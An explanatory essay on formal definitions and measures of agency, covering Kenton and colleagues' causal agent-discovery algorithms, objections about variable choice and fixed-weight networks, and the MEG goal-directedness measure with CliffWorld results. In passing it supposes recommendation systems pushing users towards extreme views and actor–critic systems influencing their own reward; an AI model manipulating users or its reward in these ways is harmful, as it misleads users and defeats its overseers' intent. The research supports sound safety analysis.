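2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally in every situation it could face, given the other agents' policies.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them by the same fixed order of preference.
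4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes through any deterministic rule, and the agents can adapt to the change.

By Theorem 1, if a system is a game that meets these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers the game's diagram exactly, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to.

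The proof first shows that the procedure finds every real decision. By Assumption 1, a decision D has a route to one of its agent's utilities, U. The experimenter sets up the environment so that each variable on the route copies the one before it and no other variable depends on D. U is then 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0, so the agent sets D to 1. If she reverses the rule for U, the agent switches to 0, even when U affects nothing else. But if she disconnects D from everything it affects, all policies yield the same utility, and the fixed order in Assumption 3 ensures that the agent keeps the same policy under both rules. The arrow from U's mechanism to D's is therefore terminal.

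A variable that isn't a utility cannot be mistaken for one. Once the experimenter has disconnected it from its effects and fixed all the other mechanisms, changing its mechanism affects only the variable itself. The agent doesn't value that variable, so an optimal agent has no reason to change its policy. Terminal edges therefore run only between each agent's utilities and its own decisions, and Assumption 1 ensures that the groups of variables they connect correspond to the agents.

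The proof contains no similar argument that a non-decision variable cannot pass for a decision, because this is Assumption 4. Kenton and colleagues present the assumption as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. If one defines a decision by its terminal edges, the assumption is true by definition, and the theorem mainly shows that the new definition agrees with the game theorist's idea of an agent as an optimal player. This is still a useful check. Because the theorem derives terminal edges from optimal behaviour, one could also try to read it as a necessity theorem.

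The definition is sensitive to Assumption 3. Suppose a mouse always steps towards the side where the cheese is more likely to be, even when p = 0.5 and its choice makes no difference. It loses nothing by doing this, but its policy still responds to q after the experimenter has disconnected its choice from its position. The arrow from q to r therefore isn't terminal, and the mouse's choice doesn't count as a decision. Algorithm 1 draws the arrow if the mouse responds to q in just one setting, but a single response in a setting where its choice has no effect is enough to stop the choice counting as a decision.

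Assumption 5 is also demanding. By varying p, the experimenter can make the mouse's position copy its choice (p = 1) or reverse it (p = 0), but she cannot make the mouse always end up on the right. For the example to meet the assumption in full, the mechanism of X would need more than a single slip probability.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post from the same research group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe the result more cautiously. They write that when one mechanism adapts to another, the adapting mechanism may belong to a decision and the other to a utility. Refined versions of these conditions are both necessary and sufficient only for ideal game-theoretic players.

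### How two agents become one

Assumption 1 excludes some systems that Kenton and colleagues would like to cover. One is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to help a human without being told what she wants. The human and the robot make two decisions each. The human's decisions depend on her preferences, and the robot can observe those decisions but not the preferences. All four decisions affect one utility, which they share.

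Algorithm 1 works as intended here, and Kenton and colleagues believe its graph is correct. Each of the four decisions responds to the mechanism of the shared utility, so four terminal edges lead out from that mechanism. But Algorithm 2 treats everything connected by terminal edges as one agent's, so it merges the human and the robot. It would also merge any team whose members all maximise one shared reward.

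Treating a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent makes some sense, but this agent would know its own preferences when it made the human's decisions and not when it made the robot's. An assistance game is meant to represent the robot's need to learn about the human, which the merged diagram hides.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate agents that share a utility. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between the mechanisms of its own decisions form no loops. In an assistance game, the best way for the human to signal her preferences depends on how the robot will interpret her behaviour, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she signals. The arrows between the mechanisms of their decisions therefore form a loop, which would be evidence that the decisions belong to different agents. Kenton and colleagues leave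 developing such a test to future work.

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a parent gives a child a gold star whenever the child tidies up. The star affects the child's utility, but the parent's utility depends only on the tidying, so the rule for giving stars benefits the parent only by changing the child's policy. When the experimenter holds the child's policy fixed, the parent has no reason to prefer one rule to another, so no terminal edge leads to the parent's policy. Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure, in which the algorithm classes one player's decision and utility as chance variables. They ask which agents learn to influence their utility in this way, and how the procedure could recognise them.

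### The choice of variables

Both algorithms start from a list of variables that someone has already chosen, and their results depend on that list. If U is missing from the model of the mouse, then X has no effects within the model, the arrow from p to r becomes terminal, and the algorithms label the mouse's position as its utility. The mouse then appears to value being on the right for its own sake. If X is missing too, the mouse's policy has nothing left to respond to, so the algorithms find no agent.

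Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, because people might talk about the design in any of these ways.

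A more serious problem would arise if the existence of an agent depended on the choice of variables. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Kenton said he expected that merging variables into coarser ones could change how many agents the procedure finds, but not whether it finds any. He said he had no results on this. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. The mouse model without X and U is weak support for this claim, because a model that omits every consequence of a choice is hardly a plausible way to look for agents.

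MacDermott and colleagues give a stronger example. They describe a mouse with essentially the same causal model as the original, but designate no variables as mechanisms, and the algorithms no longer find an agent. They conclude that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism, and they avoid the problem by defining their own measure of goal-directedness in ordinary causal models.

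Ryan Carey raised a similar objection in the comments on the post. To apply the definition to a physical system, one must first know which of its variables count as a policy, and he doubted there is an objectively right answer. He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, as in the slot-machine example. This answers the objection for an experiment with clearly separated trials, where mechanisms are whatever persists from one trial to the next. But someone still has to decide what counts as a trial and which variables to record.

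Roman Leventov questioned even this division in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, because people and other agents that reflect on their plans can change their policy in response to a single event. A modeller could sometimes avoid this problem by treating the event as an observation and the change of plan as part of a larger policy. For example, a driver who sees a flooded road and turns back may have had a policy of turning back at floods all along. But this works only if the modeller thought to include the event.

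### Thought experiments instead of measurements

Kenton and colleagues describe their procedure as an experiment that one could carry out in principle, under some assumptions. They don't run it on a real system, but work out each example's results by reasoning about what optimal agents would do. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds the qualification that the method starts from a given set of variables.

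Leventov argued that the paper therefore doesn't provide a valid method for discovering agents from data, although it repeatedly refers to experiments and real systems. Everitt replied that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the work's main value is conceptual. In his view, knowing that an experiment "could be run in principle" gives a dispute about agents a definite meaning even if nobody runs it.

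The paper's analysis of recommendation systems shows how this can help. One safety concern is that such a system could push users towards extreme views because these make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, changes in the user's opinions don't affect the system's utility, so they concluded that the system has no incentive to cause them.

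Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if users started reacting differently to recommendations. If the company fitted its user model to past clicks, as is common, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to how its recommendations influence users, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the predictions came from a source that didn't depend on these reactions, the original conclusion could stand. The 2021 diagram is the same in both cases because it has no mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust this kind of incentive analysis only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions.

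The same reasoning applies to a puzzle from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about actor–critic systems. An apparently reasonable diagram treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its goal. This implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, although in practice it clearly is. The diagram is wrong because the actor's policy would respond to a change in the critic's predictions, which makes the actor's action a decision too under the causal definition.

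But Leventov modelled a standard textbook version of the same algorithm and concluded that it is best understood as a single agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision. He disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about which parts of the system should be separate variables, and the procedure can't settle this because it takes the variables as given.

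## Does a trained network with fixed weights count as an agent?

Kenton and colleagues say that a trained network with fixed weights is generally not an agent. They compare it to a thermostat that turns on a heater whenever the room gets cold. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, making the room colder. The thermostat responds to temperature, but its rule for responding doesn't change when its actions start to have the opposite effect. If its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

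Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to policies learnt by reinforcement. A network with frozen weights keeps following the rule it has learnt even if its actions begin to have different consequences, and only retraining would change that rule. The training process therefore counts as an agent, while the frozen policy generally doesn't. They admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

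In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to call a system combined with the process that created it an agent. The combination might include engineers who died before anyone switched the thermostat on. He preferred to use "agent" for a physical object that acts according to a learnt policy, which is also what people usually mean when they ask whether a deployed network is an agent.

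### The network or its training

Suppose two companies deploy networks with identical weights. The first company trained its network by reinforcement learning, which would have produced different weights in a different environment. The second got its weights from a random number generator by chance, and would have deployed them in any environment. Only the first network has a training process with which it forms an agent. But the two networks behave identically in every situation, so a theorem that assumes only that the deployed network performs well can't prove that the network and its training together form an agent.

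A theorem could instead make an assumption about the training process. If a process produces a competent network in each of several environments that call for different behaviour, the process must adapt to the environment. This could be useful when a company retrains its system every night on new data, because the system in use then includes the training. It is much less useful for a network whose weights stay the same for months. Someone worried about that network wants to know what it will do if its actions start to have different effects, not what training another network would have produced.

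### Adaptation through the input

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. For example, a language model might stop using a command after reading in its input that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. One could describe this as adapting to new consequences, or as following an unchanged rule that takes one more observation into account.

In the mouse example, the answer depends heavily on how the system is described. A fixed-weight network could take the mouse's place. Before each move, it reads a note giving the current values of the ice parameter p and the cheese parameter q, and it goes right unless the advantage of doing so, (2p − 1)(2q − 1), is negative.

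One modeller might include the note as an object-level variable that the network observes. The network's policy is then the whole function from notes to moves. When the ice changes, the notes change but the function doesn't, so no arrow leads to the policy and the move isn't a decision.

Another modeller might leave out the note and record only the moves, the positions and whether the network gets the cheese. The policy is then the probability r that the network goes right. It responds to p and q as the optimal mouse's policy did, and it also stops responding when the choice makes no difference. The arrow from q to r is therefore terminal, and the move is a decision. Both models describe the network accurately and include the consequences of its choice.

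The verdicts differ because of the leave-one-out method. If the note is one of the variables, the experimenter holds it fixed while she changes the ice, which hides the change from the network. The same would happen with a person. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, and they point out that it is easy to tell a human about a change in ordinary language. But if the message were a variable in the model, the person's way of responding to messages might be as fixed as the network's. So if we count a person as an agent because she adapts when told about a change, we have the same reason to count the network.

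A network with fixed weights still differs from a person, who can learn about a change from experience and remember it next week. The network retains nothing once someone clears its input, unless it has another form of memory.

Leaving the input out of the model doesn't turn every responsive network into an agent:

| Fixed-weight network | Input included in the model | Input left out of the model |
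|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | Not a decision | Not a decision, because r never changes |
| Sees the cheese and heads towards it | Not a decision | Not a decision, because r follows q even when p = 0.5 |
| Reads p and q and picks the better side | Not a decision | A decision |

The network that sees the cheese goes right more often when the cheese is more often on the right, because it responds to the cheese's location. It does so even when its choice has no effect on where it ends up, and it doesn't respond to p at all.

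Including the note can also make Algorithm 1 stop with an error. The algorithm allows the note only one mechanism variable, and the note has more than one if its content depends directly on p and q. The modeller can avoid this by treating how the notes get written as a mechanism that responds to the ice and the cheese.

The agent in the repaired model may then be something other than the network. If a sensor writes the notes automatically, the model contains no decision. But suppose a keeper writes accurate notes only because they help the network reach the cheese, and would stop updating them if the network ignored them. The keeper's choice of what to write is then a decision, and the network is only the means of carrying it out, as the thermostat is for its designers.

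### Repeated trials and "proper agents"

Everitt's answer to Carey relied on repeated games such as the slot-machine example. In the merged model of that example, any change to the odds applies to both rounds, but Kenton and colleagues measure the policy only in the second round, after the algorithm has had a chance to adapt.

This procedure works less well for a deployed network. Suppose the first round is training and the developer freezes the weights before the second. Changing the odds in both rounds then produces a different network, but changing them only in the second has no effect on the policy. The merged model cannot represent a change to the second round alone, which is the relevant experiment for a network already in use.

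A network with fixed weights can, however, go through several rounds within a single input. Suppose that it chooses between two arms of a slot machine and sees the result of its previous choice. It picks the first arm at random. After a win it picks the same arm again, and after a loss it switches. This rule is simple enough to write as a table with four entries, and it never changes. The network's choice in the second round nevertheless depends on the odds:

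| Chance of winning on the left | Chance of winning on the right | Chance of picking the left arm in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the causal model leaves out the first round, the second-round policy responds to the odds only when the arms differ, so the network's choice is a decision. If the model includes the first round as something the network observes, the network's rule stays the same and its choice isn't a decision. The same ambiguity arises for a language model, because an episode can be either a whole conversation or a single exchange within it.

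The verdict also depends on how the network picks its first arm. If it always started with the left arm, its chance of picking left again would equal the chance of winning on the left. It would then respond to the odds even when both arms were equally good, so its choice would no longer count as a decision.

Carey also argued that an action cannot affect the policy that produced it, so the policy can respond only to some representation of what the action would achieve. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the coming battle would have to be for the representation to count. He concluded that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. The representation is easy to find for the network that reads notes, because it is the note, but finding the ant's would require looking inside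 the ant. The causal definition doesn't require this, since it depends only on whether the policy responds.

Everitt replied that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He said the reflex and the ant therefore reflect decisions by evolution, just as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He then suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

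By this standard, a fixed-weight network that adapts to new consequences without retraining seems to be a proper agent. Training plays the same role for the network as evolution does for humans, and Everitt's test doesn't require the weights to change during adaptation. But he didn't discuss such networks, and he described his thoughts on the subject as half-developed.

The idea also needs a stated range of changes that the system must adapt to. A language model might adapt when it reads that left and right have been swapped, but fail when it has to discover this by trial and error. Humans can't adapt to every change either. Without a stated range, almost any system could pass or fail depending on which change the experimenter tried.

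### Several accurate models of one system

The network that reads notes is a clear example of the problem MacDermott and colleagues raised when they described the same mouse with and without mechanism variables. In their example, Algorithm 1 would find an agent in the version with mechanism variables but return an error for the version without them. Both models of the network can have the required mechanism variables, yet they still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network is an agent.

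Some disputes over how to draw a variable have a factual answer. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt modelled a system whose actions a human might override, and drew an arrow from the override to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that this could be read to mean that the system sees each override before it acts. In their own diagram, the policy is a mechanism variable that responds to the rule for overriding actions, and the system doesn't observe individual overrides. Finding out what the system observes would show which diagram is right. But people can agree on what the note-reading network observes and still disagree about whether the note belongs in the model.

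The thermometer and its blueprint show how this can happen unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues explain that the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different models. If the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer, but if the model omits the blueprint, the mechanism is whatever determines which thermometer gets made, including the designer's choices.

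The same thing happens in a model of a trained network. Suppose the variables are the weights, the network's move and whether the move succeeds, and the experimenter changes what counts as success before training. Training then produces different weights, so the choice of weights is the decision and the move follows from the weights. If the model omits the weights, the move becomes the decision, because its mechanism now includes the training. If the experimenter makes the change after training, neither model contains a decision. A theorem that appears to be about a network's moves could therefore be about the network's training.

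A related problem arises in the actor–critic system if the developer freezes the critic but lets the actor keep learning. In the detailed model, the actor is still an agent, because it would adapt if someone changed the critic's predictions. But if actions started to lead to different states, the frozen critic would keep making the same predictions, so the actor would not adapt. The coarser model, which leaves out the critic, would therefore contain no agent.

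This example and the network that reads notes are both evidence against Kenton's expectation that coarser variables wouldn't change whether there are any agents, at least if leaving out a variable counts as making the model coarser. The paper is more cautious than his comment and says that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers agents.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises the point. It starts from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that someone has to make a choice before applying each requirement, and calls the set of choices a reference frame. For example, one could draw a network's boundary around all its layers and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers.

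The adaptation requirement bears most directly on networks with fixed weights. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the function from inputs to outputs has to change. The paper cites an earlier theorem by some of the same researchers that every policy can be classed as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour one considers meaningful.

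It also describes the choice of frame as arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than its examples support. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the carriage or the track, but someone standing on the track has a good reason to choose the track. The paper presents its arguments as purely philosophical and leaves open how to choose a frame, though it mentions as one possibility the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. The purpose of the question can also narrow the choice. Someone who wants to know how a deployed network will react to new consequences should consider changes made after training, and treat the network's memory as part of the system if the network will have that memory in use.

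### What a theorem has to fix in advance

A theorem about a fixed-weight network has to divide the network's input into two parts, e and o. The first part, e, contains information about which version of the environment the network is in, such as the values of p and q. The second, o, contains ordinary observations, such as where the cheese is in the current trial. The weights determine a single function π(a | o, e), the probability of action a given each input. Fixing e leaves a policy that depends only on o. The policy map assigns such a policy to each value of e, so the policy can change with e even though the weights are fixed.

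If the theorem doesn't specify how to divide the input between o and e, almost any answer is possible. The policy map is constant for every network with fixed weights if the whole input counts as o, but if the whole input counts as e, the map varies whenever the network responds to anything, including the location of the cheese in a single trial. The natural division is to put facts about how actions lead to outcomes in e and facts about the current episode in o. A theorist can specify this division because she defines the environments, but it is harder to specify for a real language model, whose input may contain both kinds of facts in the same sentence.

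A network's behavior can also depend on instructions. Suppose a network is told to fetch the cheese in half of its trials and to avoid it in the other half. To someone who didn't know about the instructions, it would seem indifferent to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that fully assessing how goal-directed such a system is requires a utility function that can depend on the instruction. But changing the instruction doesn't change what actions lead to, so responding to instructions is not enough to meet the causal definition.

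The theorem must also specify when the environment changes and how the network gets information about the change. If the change comes before training, the theorem is about the training process. If it comes afterwards, the network needs a source of information, such as a description of the change or a chance to experiment, and the theorem must specify whether the network's memory lasts long enough to use that information. The range of changes also matters, because a network might adapt only to changes that resemble its training.

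Under Richens and Everitt's premise, the system receives a label for each change instead of practice with it, so a network with fixed weights can satisfy the premise. But suppose a theorem used this premise to conclude that the system is an agent by the causal definition. If the theorem's model treated the label as just another observation, the conclusion would be false for every network with fixed weights, however well it performed.

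## How do numerical measures score how goal-directed a policy is?

Numerical measures of goal-directedness score the policy that a system follows now, so they apply to a trained network whose weights never change. Such a network is hard to classify under the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues based maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour. A mouse's MEG for cheese measures how much better than chance its movements can be predicted by assuming that it wants cheese.

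The causal model doesn't need a variable representing the system's utility. Whoever applies the measure adds a utility function as a hypothesis and tests it against the policy.

### Turning a goal into a prediction

A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes. If the hypothesis that it wants cheese allowed only perfect pursuit, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy could attain. For each, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy with exactly that expected utility. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond the stated constraint.

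In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and then moves to one side. It earns 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse can succeed 80% of the time in many ways, such as always succeeding when the cheese is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The most random way is to succeed 80% of the time on each side. The model policy does this because wanting cheese is no reason to treat the two sides differently.

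MEG is the improvement over chance that the best of these model policies achieves:

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and m is one of the maximum entropy policies for the hypothesised utility function. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, o is what it observes beforehand and k is the number of options. E is the average over episodes in which the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats (0.69 nats equal one bit).

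In a task with a single decision, every maximum entropy policy has the form

m(d | o) = exp(β × EU(d, o)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, o)),

where EU(d, o) is the expected utility of option d given the observation o, and the sum runs over all the options d′. MacDermott and colleagues call this a soft-optimal policy with rationality parameter β. At β = 0 it chooses at random. As β grows, it favours better options more strongly, and in the limit it always takes the best one. If β is negative, it favours worse options.

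Suppose that the mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy has to do the same, so exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) must equal 0.8, which gives β = log 2. This model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the moves that the mouse makes 80% of the time and 0.2 to the others. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has a log probability of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. The same calculation for other mice gives:

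| Mouse | Chance of getting the cheese | Best β | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads for the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 | log 2 | 0.19 |
| Always heads for the cheese | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Always heads away from the cheese | 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right is completely predictable, but it scores zero because the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behavior.

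MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence a policy provides that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random. If a mouse gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that result is about seven times as likely under the soft-optimal model with β = log 2 as under coin-tossing. If another mouse succeeds in all ten, that result is 1,024 times as likely under perfect pursuit as under coin-tossing.

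### Scale, bounds and zero scores

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which outcomes it favours, so it shouldn't change the score either. MEG adapts a method of inverse reinforcement learning called maximum causal entropy, whose users often insert a utility function into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13 if the utilities are 1 and −1, but −0.018 if they are 2 and −2, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MEG avoids this by letting β vary, so if the utilities double, the best β halves and the model policy stays the same.

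MEG is never negative, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the available models. Its upper limit is the sum of log k over all decisions, where k is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal one. The maximum is therefore 0.69 for a task with one two-way choice and about 139 for a task with a hundred four-way choices, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

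A perfect policy can score below the upper limit if other policies are just as good. Suppose a mouse has three exits, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the left of those two. The best model policy splits its probability evenly between the two good exits, so the mouse scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 out of a possible 1.10. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese explains why it avoids the third exit, but not why it always takes the left exit of the two good ones.

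MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, all its policies earn the same expected utility. The only model available is then the most random policy, the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance.

The invariance result also holds when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, so a policy that minimises the function scores as highly as one that maximises it. The mouse that always avoids the cheese is an example. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success. They add that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

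These versions score the mouse on the icy floor differently. This mouse sees nothing before it moves, and the causal definition doesn't count its choice as a decision. If it always goes right, the version without signs gives it a score for cheese of 0.69 in all four environments described earlier. The version with signs gives 0.69 where going right is the best choice and −0.69 where it is the worst.

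### Unknown goals and trivial ones

An investigator often doesn't know what goal a system might be pursuing. They may suspect, for example, that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. The class can be all utility functions of a chosen set of target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, in which getting the cheese has higher utility than not getting it, lower utility, or the same utility.

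The highest score means little if the class of utility functions is too broad. Any deterministic policy is the unique best policy for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. If the target variables include the system's own actions and observations, every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score, even one that was generated at random. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

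They fix this by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables and using, for example, only the states of its environment. The result then depends on which states they include. The mouse that sees the cheese but always goes right scores zero if the target is whether it gets the cheese, and 0.69 if the target is where it ends up. Even without actions, the targets can be too detailed. In a grid without randomness, the mouse's position at every step reveals each of its moves, so a utility function that could reward a different square at each step would fit any fixed route perfectly. If each square's value must stay the same throughout, far fewer routes are uniquely best. For example, a mouse that runs in circles could do at least as well by moving back and forth between the best pair of neighbouring squares on its route.

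Leaving variables out carries the opposite risk, because a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and don't take a low score as proof that a system has no goals.

They also prove a theorem about means and ends. Suppose a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, so that anyone who knows the intermediate variables learns nothing more about the outcome from the decisions. The system's score for the intermediate variables is then at least as high as its score for the outcome. For any utility function on the outcome, each value of the intermediate variables leads to an average utility. Assigning that average to each value defines a utility function on the intermediate variables that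 gives every policy the same expected utility, and hence makes the same predictions.

The result means that an investigator does not have to look far into the future for signs of a goal, because a system directed at next week's outcomes will also appear directed at tomorrow's. But it also prevents MEG from always distinguishing means from ends. On the icy floor, the mouse's choice affects its chance of cheese only through its position, so its score for position is at least as high as its score for cheese. This is true even if the mouse wants only cheese, in which case its position is not a goal under the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal.

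The theorem's condition fails for the mouse that sees the cheese before it moves. You can't tell from this mouse's final position whether it got the cheese, and its best position changes from trial to trial. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for cheese. It scores zero for position because it goes to each side equally often.

### Measurements in a small grid

When a system makes several decisions in a row, a soft-optimal policy has to account for later decisions too. MacDermott and colleagues compute it using soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the value of an option includes what a policy with the same β would go on to earn, allowing for its mistakes. The procedure works in Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities are fixed and the system always sees the current state.

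When the utility function is known, the algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy for it, and compares that policy's expected utility with the actual policy's. It raises β if the actual policy's expected utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The accuracy with which the soft-optimal policy predicts the actual policy has a single peak as β varies, so these adjustments lead to the true score.

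When the utility function is unknown, a neural network assigns a value to each state, and a search adjusts the network and β together. The search can settle on a utility function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

They tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along its top row. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. It earns 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows it one square further towards the cliff. In one experiment, the goal region covered one to four squares, and for each size they scored a policy that was optimal for it:

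| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the actual reward falls by more than half as the goal region grows to three squares, although every policy in the table is optimal. A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of pursuit. However, the score rises slightly at four squares. The score for an unknown utility function stays between 32 and 35 whatever the size of the region, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks strongly directed at those squares alone.

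In the first row, the lower bound on the score for an unknown utility function is below the score for the actual reward. The true score should be at least as high as the score for the actual reward, provided that the neural network can represent that reward, so the search probably missed the best utility function.

The other experiment used ε-greedy policies, which usually take the best action but choose at random with probability ε:

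| ε | Score for the actual reward | Score for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, with a very steep drop from the optimal policy. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, but a policy that acts at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas an ε-greedy policy is as likely to make a mistake at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. Only a model with a low β gives such mistakes much probability, and that model predicts the rest of the behaviour badly. The neural network could presumably find other utility functions under which the same mistakes lose less utility, which would explain why its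 score is more than ten times as high.

Computing MEG doesn't require a full causal model of the environment, but it does require running different policies in it, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a family of measures that is easier to compute. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. They have tested this approach in toy environments.

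### Agents and devices

MEG compares the hypothesis of a goal with pure chance. A more demanding test compares it with other explanations of the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent, described by the goal it pursues, rather than a "device", described directly by how it responds to its inputs. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also only reacts to its inputs, but the goal of winning at Go is a far shorter description than its list of weights.

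The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the observed behaviour has probability G under the agent descriptions together, and probability D under the device descriptions together. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions say that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. The device descriptions say how it responds to what is in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, so there are over 10¹⁴ device rules even without random variation. The results below are negative log probabilities, and the lower number in each row marks the better explanation:

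| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Going straight to a balloon makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary also counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. The triangle that appeared to switch goals counts as an agent only if the agent descriptions allow goals to change along the way. If they don't, the agent figure rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

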